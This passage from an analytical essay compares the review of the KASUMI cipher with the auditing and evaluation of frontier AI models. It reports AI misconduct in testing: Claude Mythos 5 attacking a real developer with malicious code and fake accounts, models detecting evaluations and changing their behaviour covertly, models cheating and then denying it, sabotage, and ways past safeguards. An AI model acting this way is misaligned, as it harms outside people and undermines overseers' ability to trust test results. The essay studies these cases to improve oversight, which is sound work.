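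A zero-knowledge proof replaces trust in a chip with mathematics. The developer first publishes a fingerprint c of the model's weights w, the numbers that determine how it behaves. For a question x and an answer y, it then proves that it knows some w for which:

H(w) = c and model(w, x) = y

Anyone can check the proof without learning anything else about the weights. In 2024 Tobin South and colleagues showed how to combine such proofs to certify a secret model's score on a public test.

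These proofs require a lot of computing. In the same year, Haochen Sun and colleagues took just under 15 minutes to prove a single run of a language model with 13 billion weights. At that speed, proving 10,000 runs one after another would take more than three months. Charnock and colleagues judged in January 2026 that such privacy tools probably still needed to be more efficient before developers could use them reliably at scale.

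| Method | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Published fingerprint | The file existed by a certain date and has not changed | Whether the results are genuine, and whether there were other tests |
| Attestation by secure hardware | A particular model produced a particular result on a particular test | Whether someone tampered with the hardware, and whether customers get the same model |
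| Zero-knowledge proof | The same, without having to trust the hardware | Whether customers get the same model |

None of these methods can show that the test was a good one. A developer could prove that its model failed every question even if the questions were irrelevant or the prompts were poor. SAGE could have published proofs of all its statistical tests on KASUMI and still have been wrong about related keys, because the mistake was in its judgement. These methods can make an auditor's work more reliable, but an expert still has to decide whether the test measured the right thing.

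### New requirements to hire auditors

In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers. The law, SB 315, had passed the state's House of Representatives by 110 votes to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). OpenAI endorsed it. Most of the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audits begin a year later (Latham & Watkins, 2026). The audits apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

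Under Illinois SB 315, an independent auditor must assess every year whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, examine its internal controls and identify any serious failures. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) reports that within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted version, and give the report to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The public will therefore get more information from these audits than it got from KASUMI's reviewers, whose reports 3GPP did not publish.

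However, the audit mainly checks whether a company follows the rules, and many of those rules come from the company's own safety framework. A developer with a vague framework could follow it perfectly and receive a good report. This is a concern because many published frameworks are vague.

Cooley, a law firm that advises technology companies, warns that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits. It suggests developers review the role of legal privilege, which can keep communications with lawyers out of court. This is normal legal advice, but it could lead companies to discourage auditors from putting problems in writing.

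The White House Accord will bring in auditors sooner. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed it in September 2026 and later accepted deadlines, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Each company is to hire an external auditor and form an internal safety team by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for its technical safety controls, and it will aim to convene an independent board committee to review compliance.

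This order is a little odd, because the companies will hire auditors a month before the deadline for the standards the auditors may have to apply. The commitments are also voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

At the signing, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described "multiple layers" of oversight, with company boards independently reviewing the auditors' reports (The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026)). Board review is important because boards can overrule managers who want to release a model too early. But none of the commitments with deadlines requires a company to publish what its auditor finds, so the public may learn only that an audit took place.

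### Who chooses the auditors, and who is qualified?

Under both the Illinois law and the Accord, developers hire their own auditors, an arrangement that has proved dangerous in accounting. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. Andersen approved accounts that hid large debts, and Enron collapsed the following year.

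An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides stronger evidence than one scandal. Industrial plants there had to hire auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors often reported levels just below the legal limit when the true levels were higher. Esther Duflo and colleagues studied 473 plants over two years. For some of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants reduced their pollution.

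AI regulators could copy the random assignment and the central fund fairly easily. Repeating the measurements would be harder, because a second team would need the same access to the model, and there is no agreed way to measure how dangerous a model is. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how effective each change would be alone.

Brundage and colleagues propose some of the usual protections. Auditors' pay should not depend on their findings, and auditors should not sell consulting to the companies they audit. People moving between developers and auditors should have to wait before working on an audit. Auditors should also avoid relying too heavily on any one client. In other industries, the warning level is often when one client provides 10% or 15% of an auditor's annual fees.

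That limit is hard to apply with so few frontier developers. If an auditor's only clients were the six companies in the Accord, and all paid the same fee, each would provide about 17% of the auditor's income. Brundage and colleagues accept that the limit may have to be higher for AI, unless auditors also find work elsewhere. They call for progress by the end of 2026 on ways to keep developers from paying auditors directly, and at AAL-3 and above they would require someone other than the developer to pay.

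Auditors also lack settled standards. The Illinois law requires them to follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices, but Brundage and colleagues write that no universally accepted, sufficiently detailed criteria exist for auditing frontier AI. KASUMI's reviewers could compare any attack with exhaustive key search, whereas an AI auditor may have to decide whether a model "significantly" helps someone make a weapon. A company could look for an auditor who interprets that word in its favor.

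To discourage this, Brundage and colleagues want an organisation that audits the auditors. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the US Congress created after Enron's collapse to inspect accounting firms. A similar body for AI could set standards, repeat some audits and withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Until such a body exists, readers will have to judge each auditor by its reputation and by how much it discloses about its work.

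The shortage of qualified people may be the hardest problem to fix quickly. An audit can require expertise in machine learning, computer security, biology and company management, and many frontier AI experts own shares in the developers. Brundage and colleagues would bar these experts from leading audits of companies they have invested in, but let them do technical work if they disclose their holdings. They also suggest training academic researchers. Because some auditors may avoid the riskiest models for fear of lawsuits they cannot afford, they propose limited legal protection for work done in good faith.

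A shortage of auditors also makes it tempting to rely on just one. 3GPP hired three outside groups to review KASUMI, and only one reported a related-key attack on five rounds of the cipher. The Illinois law and the Accord each provide for one auditor per company.

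## Where the three views part, and what evidence would settle it

Some would trust closed assessment by experts, some want public scrutiny, and others want independent auditors to examine confidential material. They all agree that nobody should publish instructions for a weapon, and few would accept a developer's word alone. Much of their disagreement is about facts: how much outsiders can learn by testing a model, whether independent checks change any verdicts, whether the tests measure the right thing, and how long a result stays true. KASUMI's history helps answer most of these questions, but AI models differ from ciphers in ways that matter for each one.

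### Can outsiders test the object themselves?

Anyone who programs KASUMI from the specification today gets the same cipher that SAGE delivered in 1999. Researchers could keep attacking it even if every phone company stopped using it. They can also find out why an attack works by trying it on altered versions, as Dunkelman and colleagues did.

A closed AI model runs on its developer's computers, so outsiders can only send it questions and read the answers. The developer can also change the model without changing its name. In 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou found that GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from other numbers fell from 84% in March to 51% in June. Other researchers questioned whether the model had lost an ability or only changed its behavior, which is hard to determine from outside.

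Developers can withdraw a model altogether. In March 2023 OpenAI gave three days' notice that it would shut down Codex, a programming model used in many published studies. After complaints, it kept Codex available to researchers. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, but the promise doesn't give outsiders a right to test them.

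A model whose weights anyone can download is much closer to a published cipher, because researchers can keep a copy and test it for as long as they like. But KASUMI's specification describes every step in a form people can follow, whereas nobody knows how to fully read a model's billions of weights. Researchers can therefore run any test they want and still not know why the model behaved as it did.

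Asking a model questions is often enough to show that a safeguard fails, because it takes only one successful attempt, but no number of failed attempts proves that a safeguard will hold. The British government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that the institute's testers found a way past the safeguards of every system they tried. The time they needed to find a general method rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold improvement.

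Testers need deeper access to explain why a model misbehaved. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had left internet access on, and the model tried to plant malicious code in a real developer's project, creating fake accounts to press the developer to approve the change. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs.

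Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues studied the incident for the institute in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (2026). They read the model's full reasoning, which they described as crucial to understanding the incident, and ran the model without its cybersecurity safeguards. They suspected that Mythos 5's training had too strongly favoured completing tasks, but could not confirm this without information about the training.

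In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published an experiment that compared different kinds of access to a model. They trained the model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data found the goal, but the fourth, which could only query the model, did not.

The experiment supports giving auditors more than public access, but it tested only one model with one planted flaw. Repeating it with many teams and different kinds of flaw would show how much each type of access helps auditors find flaws. If teams with public access found nearly all of them, there would be little reason to build an elaborate confidential audit system. If they missed most of the serious flaws, a right to test public products would not be enough, however many people exercised that right.

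### Do outside checks change the verdict?

The three groups that 3GPP paid to review KASUMI did not change the design or the conclusion that it was fit for use. Researchers who attacked it later, without a deadline, disproved SAGE's expectation about related keys but did not overturn its judgement that calls were safe. An outside check can therefore confirm the main verdict while showing that some of the reasoning behind it was wrong. Developers and outsiders have now assessed the same AI models in several cases, and most fit this pattern.

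In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. OpenAI (2025) published its results for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 alongside those for its own models. In a test of whether a model could keep a password secret, both Claude models and OpenAI's o3 got perfect scores. When OpenAI tested whether the models made up facts, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused less often but gave more false answers.

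OpenAI also tried to get the models to answer 60 forbidden questions, each disguised in about 20 ways. The Claude models scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini. But when OpenAI's researchers read many of the answers, they concluded that grading errors caused most of the gap. The grading program sometimes counted a tactful refusal as a failure, more often with the Claude models. Anyone who saw only the scores would have thought Claude's safeguards were weaker than they were.

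OpenAI wrote that Anthropic's results for OpenAI's reasoning models were similar to its own, but the comparison had other limitations. In one test, OpenAI reused conversations that its testers had developed to trip up particular models, mainly its own, which probably made the test easier for Claude. Both companies also relaxed some safeguards outside the models so that the tests could run. All the models were already on the market, so neither company had to decide whether to delay a release.

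Outside checks have led Anthropic to correct some of its facts. Its review of about 141,000 runs had found three incidents in which Claude broke into real systems during tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Anthropic staff, while assembling records for METR, noticed that the original search had missed some runs with internet access, which included a fourth incident from January 2026. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no further cases of similar severity.

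METR has also disagreed with Anthropic's reasoning. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report put the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research at "very low". METR found that the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees because most of its tests of this ability had become too easy. METR (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the report. It accepted the conclusion because of its own tests and because nobody had reported the model automating a whole field of research since its release.

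The two organisations were further apart by the summer. Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic acknowledged in August that AI was making its research significantly faster, but did not think it had doubled the pace. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

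Running the attack would have settled an argument about KASUMI, but readers of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) cannot easily judge who was right. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR listed the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss, and warned that much of the redacted material could be interpreted in more than one way.

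In these cases, outsiders mostly left the main verdict unchanged but revised the facts, the reasons or the degree of confidence behind it. A developer with weak evidence will still usually be right while its models are not yet very dangerous, and METR's first review suggests that this happened in February. That weakens the argument a supporter of closed assessment could make from these cases, that developers usually get the important decision right.

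To find out, developers could record their verdicts before each release, and outside assessors could record theirs separately. If the assessors reversed none of 60 consecutive verdicts, the true reversal rate would probably be below 5%, since a 5% rate would produce such a run only about one time in 20 (0.95^60). The assessors would need enough access to find a serious mistake, because otherwise their agreement would be weak evidence.

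### Does the test measure what it claims to?

KASUMI gives the same output for the same block and key whether a reviewer or a customer runs it. SAGE's tests may have been too narrow, but the cipher could not have worked differently during them. AI models, however, can often detect when they are being tested, and they sometimes behave differently as a result.

Britain's AI Security Institute tested a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 before the model's release. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026), the institute's account, reports that in 96% of runs the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developer intends. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the same figure and adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

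A model can consider that it might be in a test without acting on that thought. Anthropic tried to measure how often models act on it by examining their internal activity during Anthropic's own tests and counting the transcripts in which the model treated the situation as a test and let this influence a significant choice. cheema (2026) quotes the results in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*: 43% for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. But cheema objects that Anthropic says little or nothing about whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much.

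In the institute's follow-up to the Mythos 5 incident, Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated hacking exercises in which a model could make progress by attacking someone outside the exercise. They counted how often each of eight models tried to deliver malicious code to an outside person or project, and looked at why the model stopped in the other runs.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping in other runs |
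|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5's zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's because GPT-5.5 stopped mainly when an attack looked too difficult, so it might do worse when an attack looks easier.

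Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether the fall from 60% for Mythos 5 to almost nothing for Anthropic's later models happened because Anthropic had made the models better behaved or because the models had become better at recognising this kind of test. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of its runs, while the later models did so much more often. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagree about the explanation.

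Suppose a model always behaves well when it considers that it might be under test, and it considers this in 96 of 100 runs. Only the other four runs provide evidence of how it behaves when the possibility does not occur to it. If it misbehaved half the time in such cases, it would still have about a 6% chance (0.5^4) of behaving well in all four. Real models are unlikely to be this consistent, but 100 clean runs may provide far less evidence than they seem to.

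Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of runs that the results it was receiving were fabricated, so it may have attacked people it had correctly identified as imaginary. But evaluators cannot ignore such attacks, because during the July incident Mythos 5 attacked a real developer while claiming that the developer was part of the simulation.

Questioning the model about its intentions does not solve the problem. Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the July incident in a simulation and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting that the developer was real and had nothing to do with the exercise. With enough of this information, Mythos 5 usually answered correctly, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person, but it still attacked in every run. Even when the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it did so in three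 of 25 runs. A test that only asked questions would have scored the model much better than its actions justified.

Tests of ability can go wrong too. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the AI Security Institute gave five frontier models cybersecurity tasks, that all five cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked. A model that finds the answer by cheating has not shown that it can do the task, although it may have shown a different and worrying skill. The institute describes its cheating figures as lower bounds because its monitoring may have missed some cases.

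Publishing the test method would not fix this. Outsiders could judge whether a scenario is realistic and perhaps suggest a better one, but they could not learn from it what the model does when it does not suspect a test. Publication could even make later models harder to test, since published scenarios can enter their training data and teach them what tests look like. Keeping the method secret would not fix the problem either, since several models suspected the purpose of the institute's 100 exercises even though it had only just built them.

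Some evaluators have already discounted a test for this reason. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which Apollo Research tested in January 2026. Apollo found no severe misbehaviour, but the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo thought it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

Reading a model's reasoning for signs that it suspects a test helps only when the model writes its suspicion down. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that researchers examined an earlier Mythos model's internal activity and found that it recognised tests and adjusted its behaviour without mentioning this in its reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) warn in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many properties that help people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than they expected.

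The most direct experiment is to find the internal activity that represents "this is a test", suppress it, and run the test again. Anthropic tried this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, and some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. If Opus 5.5 still never attacked outsiders under the same conditions, better training would probably explain the zero in the table. If it did attack them, the zero would have been misleading.

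A second approach is to compare test results with the same model's behavior in ordinary use. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) studies whether models can tell tests from ordinary use in simulated research work. A proper comparison would need private records of how customers use the model, and suppressing internal activity requires access to the weights. Auditors with deep access therefore have a clear advantage on this question over the public and evaluators who can only send the model questions. Apollo Research (2026) makes a similar case for deeper access.

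### How long does a verdict last?

KASUMI never changed, so the 1999 verdict could go out of date only if cryptanalysts invented better attacks or somebody used the cipher differently, as the GSM Association did. The first published attack on all eight rounds came a little over five years after ETSI published the specification. A verdict on an AI model can go out of date in the same two ways, and the developer may also replace the model within weeks.

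METR (2026) tested an earlier version of Mythos 5.2 before its release. Its observations, written on 23 September, appeared nearly seven weeks later, when Anthropic released the model on 9 November. By then METR had published a fuller study of AI research at Anthropic and recommended that readers consult that instead. METR's review of the August risk report came out four days before the release, on 5 November, but assessed Anthropic's models as of 15 July.

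These delays matter because a new model can behave much better or much worse than the previous one, and its name gives little indication of which. In the table above, Mythos 5 tried to attack outsiders in 60% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. In other tests, the AI Security Institute found that Claude Mythos Preview continued to sabotage a task about twice as often as Opus 4.6, while Opus 4.7 did not seem to share the problem.

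A model can also become more capable without any change to its weights. In 2023 Tom Davidson and colleagues estimated that most of the additions they studied, such as software tools and better prompting, improved performance on some tasks as much as a fivefold increase in training computation would have. An evaluator who tests a model with today's tools may therefore underestimate what people will do with the same model next year. By contrast, improving a phone could not weaken the KASUMI cipher it used, although users could misuse the cipher.

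Anthropic has changed some of its risk ratings within months. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that between February and August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned behaviour in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also revised its rating for known chemical and biological weapons after discovering a gap in its classifiers' coverage of contractors' chats, which meant the original rating had been based on a false belief about the safeguards.

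The tests also become less useful over time. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that models' research abilities are becoming harder to measure.

Developers can deal with part of the problem by saying what a verdict covers. Anthropic tried this in 2025, arguing that its verdict on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 also applied to future models within a stated scope, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). This is more useful than a verdict with no limits, but it relies on the developer choosing the right limits. SAGE also stated the conditions its judgement depended on, but later users paid little attention to them.

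Nobody has properly measured how long these verdicts stay accurate. A developer could keep a copy of each model it assesses and let evaluators repeat the assessment every three months with the best tools available at the time. The evaluators could also check how well the old verdict predicts the results for each new version. If verdicts usually stayed accurate for a year, a thorough audit before release might be enough. If they often failed within two or three months, a slow and careful review would be out of date by the time anyone read it, and assessors would need continuous access.

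### KASUMI and Mythos 5.2 side by side

The table compares KASUMI's review with the November 2026 assessment of Mythos 5.2. For KASUMI, it separates what was confidential during the review from what was eventually made public.

| What can be open or closed | KASUMI | Claude Mythos 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| The object assessed | Closed during the review; anyone could test it from September 2000 | The public can query Fable 5.2, the same model with stronger safeguards, but cannot keep a copy |
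| The method | Closed at first; published in detail in late 2000 | Anthropic describes the types of test but withholds dangerous questions and most transcripts |
| The results | The task force's findings in detail; the paid reviews only in summary | Many scores are public; Anthropic redacted much of METR's key evidence on AI research |
| The reasons | A sentence or short paragraph for each design change | A threshold defined in words, with no stated cut-off for biology |
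| The assessors and their terms | Three named groups with four weeks each, but no record of who found what | METR is named and unpaid; Anthropic could review and edit its summary |
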